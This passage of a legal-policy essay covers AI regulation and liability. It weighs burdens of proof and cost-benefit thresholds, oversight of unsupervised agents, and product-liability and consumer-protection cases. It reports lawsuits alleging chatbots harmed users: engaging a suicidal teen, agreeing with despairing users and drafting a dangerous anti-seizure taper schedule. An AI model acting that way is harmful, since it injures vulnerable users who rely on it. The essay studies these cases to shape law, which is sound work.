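Some differences apply to one kind of AI and hardly at all to another. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, warn that legislators keep writing one law for both task-specific and general-purpose AI. A task-specific system predicts one thing, such as whether a tenant will pay the rent, and its developers train it on past cases with known answers. Developers train a general-purpose model mostly by having it fill in missing pieces of text or other data, and people then use it for tasks nobody trained it to do. New Mexico's HB 60, for example, covers systems that generate content but requires companies to disclose the "factors in the data" behind an output, which makes sense for a tenant score and very little for a chatbot's essay.

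Wang and colleagues identify four ways in which general-purpose models break rules that regulators developed for predictive systems.

- **What to regulate.** Software that scores tenants, borrowers and job applicants raises similar worries about fairness and explanation, so one set of rules can cover it all. A general-purpose model can score tenants too, but it can also write children's stories and computer code, which have little in common as risks.
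- **How to test.** To check a predictive system, evaluators hold back some past cases and see whether it gets them right. A general-purpose model has no single task to get right. Its score on a standard set of questions may say little about how it will do at a particular job, especially after a customer has adapted it.
- **Which law applies.** General-purpose models raise questions of copyright, defamation and weapons security that hardly came up with predictive systems. Each of these fields has its own experts and its own tolerance for risk.
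- **Who is responsible.** The developer of a predictive system often builds it together with the customer and knows what it is for. With a general-purpose model, one company may train it, another adapt it and a third build it into a product.

Wang and colleagues apply something like the same-treatment test to AI's generality. The law does not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan by phone, or computer makers for research done on a laptop. This comparison supports regulating a model's uses rather than the model itself. It is imperfect, because a telephone only carries a fraudster's words, while a model can write them. An educated person may be a closer match. The law doesn't restrict people's general abilities, but it requires them to have a license to practice medicine and punishes them if they help with a fraud.

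A rule about the model itself tends to rely on an easily measured feature, such as the amount of computing used to train it. That measure can miss harmful small models and cover harmless large ones. It also gives companies a reason to design models that fall outside the definition. Wang and colleagues give the example of European rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted one laboratory technique. Seed producers turned to causing random mutations with chemicals or radiation, and the resulting crops may be as risky or riskier.

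Wang and colleagues would still accept such a rule as a last resort, if a technology-neutral rule is impractical, if the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and if the rule's benefits exceed its harms. The strongest candidates for this exception are the catastrophic risks that people associate with the most capable models.

Long supply chains are not new either. Cars contain parts from many suppliers, and American product liability law can hold every seller of a defective product liable to the injured person, leaving the sellers to divide the damages among themselves. A company that supplies only a component is generally liable if the component was defective or if the company took a substantial part in building it into the product. That doctrine relies on a distinction between the component and the product. Wang and colleagues argue that this distinction is lost when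 a customer retrains a model, because the model's behavior can no longer be separated into the developer's part and the customer's part.

This seems right about the adapted model, but the original usually still exists. An investigator could give both versions the same input and see whether the harmful behavior was there before the customer changed the model. In the same way, a laboratory can test flour from the sack a bakery used, even though nobody can take the flour back out of the cake. Testing both models works only if somebody keeps the original and a record of the changes, so the difference supports a duty to keep records. It doesn't support excusing everyone in the chain, and Wang and colleagues say that the developers of the original models should not escape responsibility.

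### Unpredictable output and acting without supervision

The law has long dealt with unpredictable harm. Dog owners don't know whom their dog will bite, and employers can't predict every mistake their staff will make, but courts have found ways to hold both liable. Calo's argument about emergence showed that a harm nobody could foresee is hard to fit into negligence law. Herbosch adds, however, that negligence usually requires people to foresee only the category of harm, not the exact harm. The maker of a self-driving car can't say which pedestrian it might hit, or why, but knows that it might hit one.

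Herbosch thinks many lawyers miss this because they attribute the abilities of future AI to current systems. Herbosch cites a 2018 article in which Yavar Bathaee argued that AI creates a problem for the law of causation. Herbosch replies that this argument implies a lack of foreseeability that would fit artificial general intelligence, which could act in any domain as people can, but not the AI of the time. Existing AI is "weak", meaning that it works within a limited domain, so the range of possible outputs is foreseeable even if a particular output is surprising.

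That criticism was fair for claims about the software of 2018, but it fits the leading models of late 2026 poorly. A program that only reads X-rays can make a narrow range of mistakes, such as missing a tumor. A single leading model can answer medical questions, draft contracts and look for security flaws. Companies also run these models as agents, which carry out long tasks by using other software and often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Herbosch classes general-purpose models as weak because they fall short of artificial general intelligence, but the argument about foreseeability depends on a narrow domain, which these models don't have. Wang and colleagues, writing in the same year, conclude that many eventual uses of such models are hard or impossible to foresee.

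Herbosch's conclusion may still hold for many ordinary harms. A company that gives an agent access to its customer records can foresee that the agent might delete or leak them, even if it can't predict what the agent will do at each step. The difficulty is with kinds of harm that nobody had thought of, which are more likely with a general agent than with an X-ray reader.

Herbosch's warning still applies to anyone who cites an ability without saying which system has it. Companies that want an exemption can make the same mistake, such as by asking for a waiver today because AI will soon outperform doctors. Anyone arguing for a special rule or an exemption should name the system, give the date, and show what it did when tested.

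Acting without supervision is the newest of the seven differences in degree, though elevators have run without operators for generations. An elevator can do only a few things, so engineers can check all of them in advance, which is impossible with a general agent. A better comparison is an employee working a night shift alone. Employers are allowed to arrange this, and they are generally responsible for what the employee does at work. But the employee also has a personal reason to behave, because misconduct can lead to dismissal or prison. An AI agent faces neither penalty, so a rule that works partly by deterring the person who acts would need to put more pressure on the company that runs the agent.

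Under the same-treatment test, a company should give an agent only the access it would give a new contractor who had the same record of mistakes and whose work nobody checked. Where the company would check a contractor's work, it should check the agent's. Herbosch's account of negligence law suggests that less accurate systems generally need closer human oversight, as do systems that can do more serious harm. A company that can show its agent is reliable at a low-risk task can reasonably let it work unsupervised, as it would an experienced employee.

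## Step 3: decide who must prove what

Aurora lost its first bid to use cab-mounted beacons because the evidence was thin, so the rule requiring warning triangles stayed in force. Nobody had shown that the beacons were dangerous. If the law had required FMCSA to prove them unsafe, the trucks could have used them on the same evidence.

People who argue about the burden of proof tend to run three questions together:

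- Who has to produce the evidence?
- How strong does it have to be?
- What happens if nobody knows?

The duty to provide evidence and the duty to persuade the court can fall on different parties. For example, a law could require an AI developer to hand over its test results but leave the government to prove that the product is dangerous.

### Three defaults for when nobody knows

Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, a product stays off the market until its developer proves that it will do no harm, which is impossible. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment states a weak form: where serious or irreversible damage threatens, scientific doubt is no reason to put off cost-effective measures. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein found such weak versions sensible, because regulators may have good reason to limit a suspected carcinogen before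 the science is settled. He objected that the strong form forbids everything, including regulation, since banning a product creates risks too.

The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* replies that the two sides' risks are often far from equal. A country that avoids offshore drilling by building nuclear plants trades one risk for another, but a country that avoids it by saving energy mostly gives up oil company profits. AI products differ in the same way. Delaying a driving system that crashes less often than people do would lead to more deaths, while delaying a chatbot that plays a teenager's best friend probably would not.

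Permissionless innovation reverses the default by putting the burden of proof on anyone who wants a precautionary rule. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), Adam Thierer, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, argued that people should be free to try new technologies unless somebody makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and that advocates of a precautionary rule should support it with a benefit-cost analysis. The position is less radical than its name suggests. Thierer observed in *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) that most people who use the phrase mean something like "don't rush to regulate". He also accepts restrictions on uranium and bazookas, and thinks precaution might make sense when a harm is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic.

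Few suspected harms from AI would meet all five conditions. Requiring a high probability of catastrophe also seems a mistake, because the worse a harm would be, the less likely it needs to be to worry a regulator. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer (2025) contrasted Europe's "regulate-first" policy with America's "try-first" one. Thierer wanted states to police harmful uses of AI afterward, under general laws, but wanted federal bodies to oversee the safety of the most capable models.

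A third default keeps the existing rule unless someone can justify changing it, whether by adding a requirement for AI or by granting an exemption. Ohrenschall, who wanted an operator in every heavy autonomous truck, and Aurora, which wanted to do without warning triangles, would both start with the burden of proof. Neither a critic of AI nor a company could win just by pointing out that the other side hasn't proved its case.

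Permissionless innovation works less well when a company asks for relief from a rule, because the rule usually binds its competitors too. Thierer would "deregulate down", lifting the rule for the competitors as well. That may be good policy, but it is an argument against the rule and has nothing to do with AI.

### Dickinson's case for general law

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes the fullest recent case for keeping the baseline. *Law Proofing the Future* begins with a historical pattern: people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then pass laws to control it. The Catholic Church first welcomed printing as a "divine art", but after reformers began using it, the Church banned books and required papal approval for new ones. In 1954, after a psychiatrist blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency and the Senate held hearings, publishers adopted a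 code that kept comics tame for decades.

Elevators are the closest parallel to AI, because early ones were dangerous. Courts applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care to them, but legislatures also passed detailed laws on rope strength and operator qualifications. A 1901 Minnesota law required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson remarks that the operators' union must have welcomed it.

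Dickinson blames such laws partly on ignorance. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge a planner would need is scattered among millions of people, who could not write much of it down. To regulate driverless cars well, legislators would have to understand the sensors, how people in each town drive, and how much risk those people would accept for convenience. Researchers have studied alcohol for a century and still disagree about whether moderate drinking is bad for you, so Dickinson doubts that legislators can write wise rules for generative AI.

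Lawmakers who lack knowledge ask the companies that have it, and those companies favor rules that suit them. Dickinson's example is California's 2018 privacy act. Legislators passed it in a hurry to head off a ballot initiative funded by a real estate developer, and they relied partly on lobbyists' wording, which softened the requirements. Large firms could also absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. Dickinson concedes that the act expanded users' rights.

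Officials who enforce a new law cannot pursue every violation, so they may target political enemies or cases that make headlines. They also fear some mistakes more than others. For example, the public blames the FDA when it approves a harmful drug, but hardly anybody notices the patients who die waiting for a good one.

Finally, laws are hard to update. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 with hackers in mind, and in 1996 extended it to practically any computer connected to the internet. Once most people worked on computers, prosecutors could argue that an employee who checked personal email against company policy had broken a federal law. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a license plate for private reasons.

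Dickinson therefore wants lawmakers to rely on general rules, applied mostly by courts, and to let innovation proceed until it demonstrably causes harm. The paper calls this a "jurisprudential allocation of burdens".

### Replies to Dickinson

Much of this argument is persuasive, and it counts against exemptions as well as extra duties. Companies can influence the wording of an exemption as easily as the wording of a restriction, and Dickinson criticizes the special immunity that Congress gave online services. But the advice to rely on general law can conflict with the advice to let innovation proceed, because general law sometimes requires permission first. A new drug needs approval whether a chemist or an AI designed it. A company that wants to skip that approval because it used AI is asking for special treatment, so Dickinson's warnings about special rules support making the company prove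 its case.

The baseline is also a choice, often one made before AI existed. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organization that shares Dickinson's preference for waiting, told the White House's science office that many federal rules assume a human operator. For example, a pilot must hold a medical certificate, which makes no sense for an autonomous aircraft. Nobody chose that rule by weighing the risks of such aircraft. If a company needed strong evidence to overcome the rule before flying one, it would face that burden only because of an accident of drafting.

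Judges make choices too. One of Dickinson's footnotes cites an 1895 Wisconsin case in which the court dismissed an injury claim against an elevator manufacturer because the injured person had no contract with the company. Anyone who defended the general law of 1895 against special rules for elevators would also have been defending that result. The baseline deserves the benefit of the doubt when the people who made it considered the risk in question, and much less when it covers AI by accident.

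Courts also act only after somebody gets hurt. Risk regulation, as Kaminski describes it in *The Developing Law of AI*, tries to reduce harm across a whole population before it happens, often through an expert agency. Some early elevator statutes did this by requiring safety clutches and automatic doors. Those requirements seem sensible, and Americans evidently kept building elevators under them.

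General law was not enough for cars or drugs either. In 1916 a motorist won a claim against Buick over a defective wheel only because New York's highest court dropped the requirement that he have a contract with the manufacturer. Congress added federal safety standards for cars in 1966. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans. Its maker had broken no law by failing to test it, and the government could seize the bottles only because the label said "elixir", which implied that they contained alcohol. The next year Congress required drug makers to provide evidence of safety.

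Dickinson would accept some of this. The paper says that new technology "very often" requires legal innovation, and it approves of how courts made it easier to sue manufacturers. It objects to legislatures acting early. But a legislature passed the drug law, and passing it a year earlier would have saved those 100 people.

Waiting for the courts would also leave companies uncertain for years while judges worked out how old laws apply to AI. According to Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, uncertainty about rules discourages investment, especially by smaller firms.

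### How much proof is enough

None of the three defaults settles how strong the evidence has to be, but simple arithmetic can help. Suppose officials suspect that an AI product does harm, and somebody proposes a safety rule. The rule would cost *C* dollars a year whether or not the suspicion is right, including the value of anything it delays or prevents. If the suspicion is right, the rule would prevent *H* dollars of harm a year. If *p* is the probability that the suspicion is right, the rule prevents *pH* a year on average. It is therefore worth adopting when

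*pH* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*.

To take invented figures, if the rule costs $50 million a year and would prevent $400 million of harm, the break-even probability is 50/400, or 12.5 percent. Officials who think the risk has a one in five chance of being real should adopt the rule, even though they think the risk is probably not real.

Relief, by contrast, saves *S* dollars a year for certain but adds *G* dollars of harm if the suspicion is right. It is worth granting when *S* > *pG*, that is, when *p* < *S*/*G*. The figures in this table are also illustrative.

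| Request | Certain cost or saving a year | Harm at stake a year if the risk is real | Say yes when the probability is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra duty, cheap for the harm it prevents | $50 million cost | $400 million | above 12.5% |
| Extra duty, expensive for the harm it prevents | $300 million cost | $400 million | above 75% |
| Relief from a rule against a large harm | $50 million saving | $400 million | below 12.5% |
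| Relief from a rule against a severe harm | $20 million saving | $1 billion | below 2% |
| Relief from a rule against a mild harm | $30 million saving | $40 million | below 75% |

The break-even point is 12.5 percent both for the cheap extra duty and for relief from a rule against a large harm, because refusing that relief means keeping a $50 million rule that may prevent $400 million of harm. So the amount of proof required depends on the stakes, not on whether the request is for an extra duty or for relief from one. A company that wants relief from a rule against a severe harm needs very good evidence that the risk is small, but it needs little evidence if the harm is mild.

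*H* is the harm that the rule would prevent, which may be much less than the harm AI does. If a problem costs $1.6 billion a year and the rule would stop a quarter of it, *H* is $400 million. For a regulator that values each prevented death at $13 million, that is equivalent to preventing about 30 deaths a year.

Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, which amounts to a break-even point of 50 percent. That makes sense when mistakes in either direction are equally bad, but it would block many rules that impose small burdens to prevent large harms. Thierer's condition that a harm be "highly probable" has the same fault. The strong precautionary principle has the opposite fault because it puts the break-even point near zero, however burdensome the rule is.

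Nobody has to know *p* exactly. A rule with a break-even point of 12.5 percent should fail if careful estimates run from 1 to 5 percent, and pass if they run from 20 to 60 percent. The choice of default matters when the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, as with a range of 5 to 30 percent. The baseline should then usually stay in place, unless it covers AI only by accident or a trial could narrow the range.

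The arithmetic is least reliable for catastrophes. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and a rule against it costs $1 billion, the break-even risk is 0.1 percent, and no one can tell a 0.1 percent risk from a 0.01 percent risk by intuition. Advocates could justify almost any rule by imagining a large enough disaster, so they should have to explain how the disaster would happen and which abilities, shown in tests, make it possible. But they should not have to know the odds. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) defends special precautions against worst cases, partly because people underestimate how much catastrophic losses matter.

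### Four adjustments

**Irreversible harm.** Losses that nobody can make good deserve more weight than their yearly cost suggests. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes paying a premium to freeze the status quo and keep options open while new information comes in. ICLE uses the same idea to argue for waiting, since a government that holds off can still regulate later, while companies may never recover the cost of a premature rule. Regulators can choose between acting early and waiting by comparing how hard each mistake would be to undo. Congress can put an expiry date on a reporting requirement, but a developer can't recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs one way. A more useful test is whether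 money or repairs could restore roughly what people had.

Thierer expects people who want a safety rule to support it with a benefit-cost analysis, but the crash logs, test results and complaints they would need usually belong to the company. Whoever can supply the evidence most easily should have to produce it, even if the other side has to prove the case. Courts already do something similar under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If an accident normally happens only through carelessness, the court presumes that the defendant was careless, and the defendant has to show otherwise. Dickinson cites lawsuits over sudden acceleration in Toyotas, which a federal court allowed to continue even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify a precise software bug.

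A regulator could treat missing data the same way. If a company refuses to share its test results, the regulator could assume the highest plausible risk. Companies that want relief should have to submit all their tests, including those with unfavorable results. Paperwork burdens small firms most, so regulators should start with records that companies already keep.

**The value of a trial.** Suppose relief would save $50 million a year but has a 20 percent chance of causing $400 million of harm a year. It would lose $30 million a year on average, so officials should refuse it. Suppose instead they allow it for one year at a tenth of the scale. The trial saves $5 million and causes an average of $8 million of harm, for an average net cost of $3 million. If the trial shows whether the relief is safe, there is an 80 percent chance that it is and that it saves $50 million every year afterward,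 an average gain of $40 million a year.

A trial is much less informative if the harm is rare. A program that makes a serious error once in 10,000 uses has about a 90 percent chance of making none in 1,000 uses. It would take about 30,000 uses with no serious error to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. A trial also cannot reveal harms that take years to appear.

ICLE recommends commercial spaceflight as a model. In 2004 Congress stopped the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from regulating the safety of passengers on private spacecraft, unless there was a serious incident, so that companies could gain experience first. ICLE thinks the agency now has enough data to write standards. But Congress set the ban to expire in 2012 and then extended it several times, and a trial that never ends is just an exemption from regulation. Before a trial starts, officials should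 set its end date and the results that would stop it early.

**Harm to people who did not choose the risk.** Under the spaceflight law, companies had to tell passengers about the dangers and get their written consent, while the FAA kept protecting everyone else. The break-even formula ignores this distinction by treating a dollar of a company's savings as equal to a dollar of a bystander's injuries. A regulator could count harm to bystanders double, which would lower the break-even point for the $50 million relief from 12.5 to 6.25 percent. No formula can supply the right weight, but officials can disclose which one they used. They should also check that any consent is real. A rocket passenger chooses the risk, but a tenant whose landlord uses screening software can avoid the software only by finding another place to live.

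## Step 4: check whether liability after the harm is enough

Lawsuits can make a special rule unnecessary. A company that expects to pay for the injuries its product causes has a reason to prevent them, and nobody has to write a detailed rule beforehand. Companies that want relief from regulation often argue that victims can sue if anything goes wrong. The strength of that argument depends on whether victims could prove their case and whether the company could pay.

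In the United States, an injured person can usually try four kinds of claim.

| Claim | What the injured person must show | Where AI makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | A defect in the product caused the injury | Software may not count as a product, and its output varies |
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of injury | Courts have few standards for what a careful developer does |
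| Professional malpractice | A professional fell below the standard of care and so caused harm | The standard for using software is still forming, and software has no license |
| Consumer protection | A business misled or unfairly treated its customers | A company that promises little is hard to catch |

### Is a chatbot a product?

Judges developed strict product liability, which applies even when the maker wasn't careless, for things like cars and water heaters, and they have generally refused to treat ideas or words as products. For example, people who blamed killings on violent video games have lost in court. A chatbot is software that produces words, so lawyers can argue either way about whether it is a product.

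In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI versions of real or fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had been talking to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character on the app before he died by suicide. The company argued that its app was a service, so product liability did not apply.

In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. The court treated the app as a product where her complaint concerned its design, but not where it concerned ideas or expressions in the app. Her product claims could therefore rest on the app's failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of any way for users to exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms, but not on the sexual messages themselves. The court drew partly on a Florida case in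 which a pedestrian claimed that Lyft's app had distracted the driver who hit him, a claim unrelated to any ideas the app expressed.

The line is harder to draw for a chatbot, because its developer trains it to talk in a certain way. A model's tendency to agree with whatever a despairing user says is a design choice, but it is expressed entirely in words. The court did not have to resolve this problem, because Garcia had alleged enough ordinary defects.

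Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole lawsuit because its users had a right to receive the chatbot's speech. The court said it was not prepared to call the output speech at that stage, mainly because the company compared it to video games and social media without explaining why the comparisons fit. A higher court could decide otherwise. The argument that AI needs no new rules because victims can sue has to account for the fact that some defendants are disputing victims' ability to sue.

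Garcia had also sued Google, and the court let her argue that Google had supplied a defective component. She alleged that Google contributed its models and the computing infrastructure the service needed. Merely working with a manufacturer to design a part may not be enough to make a supplier liable. The court mentioned a supplier that had worked with Saturn on car seats and was not liable on that basis.

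The decision settled only which claims could continue, and at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats the decision as an extension of the reasoning in earlier cases over social media addiction. The law professor Eric Goldman was more skeptical in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, where he expected the ruling to encourage more lawsuits, which might fail or might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

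In January 2026, before a jury could hear Garcia's evidence, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle her lawsuit and four others (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The companies did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Settlements spare families a trial, but they give other developers no precedent about which designs are defective.

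The lawsuits may still have changed the product. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats. It was also facing an FTC inquiry by then, so we can't attribute the change to liability alone.

### Defects and causes when the output varies

Herbosch describes the two tests that courts mostly use to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than a reasonable consumer would expect. Under the cost-benefit test, it is defective if the manufacturer did not use a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger.

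Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for negligence in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. If *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it, and *L* the loss, then leaving out the precaution is negligent when *B* < *PL*. A court using this formula makes the same cost-benefit comparison as in Step 3, but after the accident.

One bad answer is weak evidence of a defective design. A model might answer the same message safely 999 times and dangerously once, and no model that answers medical questions will always be right. A design defect would mean that the model gives dangerous answers more often than a feasible alternative would. Experts could measure this by sending the same conversation to the model and the alternative thousands of times.

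Even then, it can be hard to prove that the defect caused a particular victim's injury. Suppose 10,000 people use a medical chatbot whose developer skipped an obvious safety test, and 12 of them are injured. A careful developer's version would have injured 8, so the carelessness injured 4 people, but nobody knows which 4. Each victim can show only a 33 percent chance (4 in 12) that carelessness was the cause. Civil courts require more than 50 percent, so all 12 could lose, and the developer would pay nothing. If the careless version had injured 20 people, the chance would be 60 percent (12 in 20), and all 20 could win.

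Herbosch suggests that probabilistic doctrines might help. Under the "loss of chance" doctrine, a patient can get damages for a reduced chance of recovery, but courts mostly limit it to medical malpractice. The same approach here would give each of the 12 victims a third of their losses, so the developer would pay for exactly 4 injuries. This solution isn't specific to AI and would suit chemical leaks equally well.

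Causation is especially hard to prove when a person's own decision comes between the chatbot and the injury. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) notes that Setzer had been struggling with his mental health. In October 2026, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. The family's lawyers say that he had no history of mental health problems and that the police found no family or emotional cause, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the organizations representing the family. That would rule out some other explanations, though OpenAI will have its own account. The lawyers expect the lawsuit to join the cases a California court is handling together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*.

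When a chatbot user hurts somebody else, the plaintiff also has to show that the developer owed the victim a duty. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI is asking a federal court to dismiss a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. In Garcia's case, the court found that the allegation that the company had released an app with risks it knew about and could control was enough to support a duty. A court could accept that reasoning and still find that one user's crime was unforeseeable.

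Chat logs should make these cases easier to prove than most, because the company may have a full transcript of the conversation. But the company can withhold it. Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that she had not seen her son's final messages because the company claimed they were trade secrets. Herbosch points out that the injured person may be a bystander with no access to the system, and that developers may not have kept the records.

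American plaintiffs can usually demand internal documents once a judge lets their case continue, so the Florida ruling mattered even though that case never reached trial. But a court can't order a company to hand over a log it deleted years ago, which is another reason to require companies to keep records.

### Two doctors and a recommendation

A bad outcome is malpractice only if the doctor caused it by falling below the standard of care, meaning what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done.

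Suppose a program recommends ten times the usual dose of a blood thinner, the doctor prescribes it, and the patient bleeds. The doctor is probably liable, because a competent colleague would have questioned the dose. The software's error is no more of an excuse than a misprint in a textbook would be.

Now suppose the program recommends the usual dose, but the patient has a rare condition that makes it dangerous. If competent doctors would have missed the condition too, this doctor probably met the standard. The patient would have to sue the program's maker instead.

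Suppose instead that the program correctly detects the rare condition and recommends half the usual dose, but the doctor sees no reason for this and prescribes the usual one. The doctor is probably not liable if most colleagues would have done the same. That changes if a simple blood test would have confirmed the warning, because a competent doctor looks into a credible warning whether it comes from a program or a nurse. The standard would also change if the program had a proven record and most specialists relied on it, because a doctor would then need a good reason to ignore it.

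The standard of care does not require a doctor to obey the software. A doctor who follows its advice should check that it makes sense for the patient, and one who overrides it should be able to give a medical reason, preferably one noted in the patient's record.

Doctors who fear lawsuits can protect themselves by accepting the software's advice only when it matches what they would have done anyway. The software is then least useful when it detects something that doctors miss. Specialist societies can reduce this problem without a new liability law by publishing guidelines on which programs deserve trust and for what, as they do for laboratory tests.

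Patients who consult a chatbot on their own have no doctor to sue. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by parents who say ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to taper off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. They argue that ChatGPT was in effect practicing medicine without a license. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a Florida pastor's claim that ChatGPT's advice led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

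The result of the same-treatment test depends on what the chatbot did. A friend who says that a cough is probably nothing rarely owes anyone compensation. An unlicensed stranger who draws up drug schedules for the public would be in serious legal trouble, and the parents allege something closer to that.

### Promises about safety

Consumer protection law avoids some of these difficulties. A state that accuses a company of misleading the public about safety usually doesn't have to prove that the company's software counts as a product or that it caused a particular death.

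On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and Nebraska, filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The states cite the app's age rating (12+ or 13+) and an unfulfilled pledge to spend more of the company's computing power on safety research. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa's suit includes a separate count about the company's testing of autonomous agents. Florida had already sued in June.

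This approach works best against companies that make promises. A developer that advertised its chatbot as experimental and said nothing about safety would be harder to sue for deception, even if the chatbot were more dangerous. States can also challenge unfair practices, but those cases require more argument about what the company should have done.

The FTC can bring similar cases nationally. In September 2024 it announced five cases against companies that it said had used AI to deceive people or help others do so. One of them, DoNotPay, had advertised a "robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000. Another, Rytr, sold a writing assistant that could produce customer reviews, and the FTC ordered it to stop offering the review feature. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency set aside the Rytr order. It said that the complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order unduly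 burdened AI innovation.

There was a good technology-neutral case for dropping the order against Rytr, because its tool could write honest reviews as well as fake ones, and nobody holds the maker of a word processor responsible for fake reviews. The burden on AI innovation, however, is a reason that applies only to AI companies. A company that sold fake reviews written by people could not use it.

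The FTC has continued to pursue false claims about what AI can do. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised an AI-text detector as 98 percent accurate, but the detector was only 53 percent accurate in tests on general content. States have brought such cases too. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes hospital records, over its claims about how rarely the software made things up.

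Some states have rules that mention AI only to clarify that general law covers it and to keep it from becoming an excuse. In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, Lyons (2025) praises a Utah law under which using AI is no defense to a violation of consumer protection law, and an advisory from the Massachusetts attorney general on how existing statutes apply to AI. California has since passed a law that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

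### Europe changes the general rule

The European Union's revision of its 1985 Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, but excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Victims can claim for medically recognized psychological harm as well as physical injury, which matters for chatbots. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise after the sale from software updates under its control or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

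The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim:

- If the victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
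- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. They address much of the problem with logs and causation without a special regime for AI, because they apply equally to a faulty insulin pump and a chatbot. The duty to disclose changes more in Europe than it would in the United States, because European courts have generally given plaintiffs less access to the other side's documents.

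The directive compensates people only for injury, damage to property and loss of data, so someone refused a loan by a faulty program cannot claim under it. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault under national law. Herbosch notes that it included a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output, and in some cases a presumption of fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Some governments and industry groups thought that the new product rules and the EU's AI Act had made it redundant. They had a point about physical injuries, but the overlap was much smaller for other kinds of harm.

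### American bills in both directions

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products under federal law. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue developers over defective designs or missing warnings. Developers could not use their terms of service to avoid this liability.

Lyons objects to liability rules written for AI. A job candidate rejected because of race suffers the same harm, Lyons argues, whether the cause was a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm. Lyons also argues that special penalties would discourage companies from using AI even where it is fairer than people. This is a good objection to higher penalties for AI, but the AI LEAD Act mostly applies the rules that car manufacturers already face. A better objection to the Act is that it covers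 only AI. If an ordinary program with a fatal bug escapes product liability because it is software, Congress should fix that too, as Europe has.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also proposed in 2025, would make AI developers immune from civil lawsuits over a tool's errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish specified information about the model's design and limitations, and they would lose the immunity if they acted recklessly or fraudulently.

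Drug law has a partial precedent. A manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors, who are supposed to pass on what matters. But the manufacturer can still be liable if the drug itself is defective, so Lummis's bill goes further. In the case of the patient with the rare condition who received the usual dose, the malpractice claim fails because the doctor met the standard of care. The bill would also block a product claim against the developer, leaving the patient to bear the whole loss.

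A weaker safe harbor would be easier to defend. Courts could presume that a developer took reasonable care if it followed a recognized safety standard, unless victims showed that it ignored a danger the standard had missed. That would give careful developers some certainty while still leaving patients someone to sue.

### When the company cannot pay

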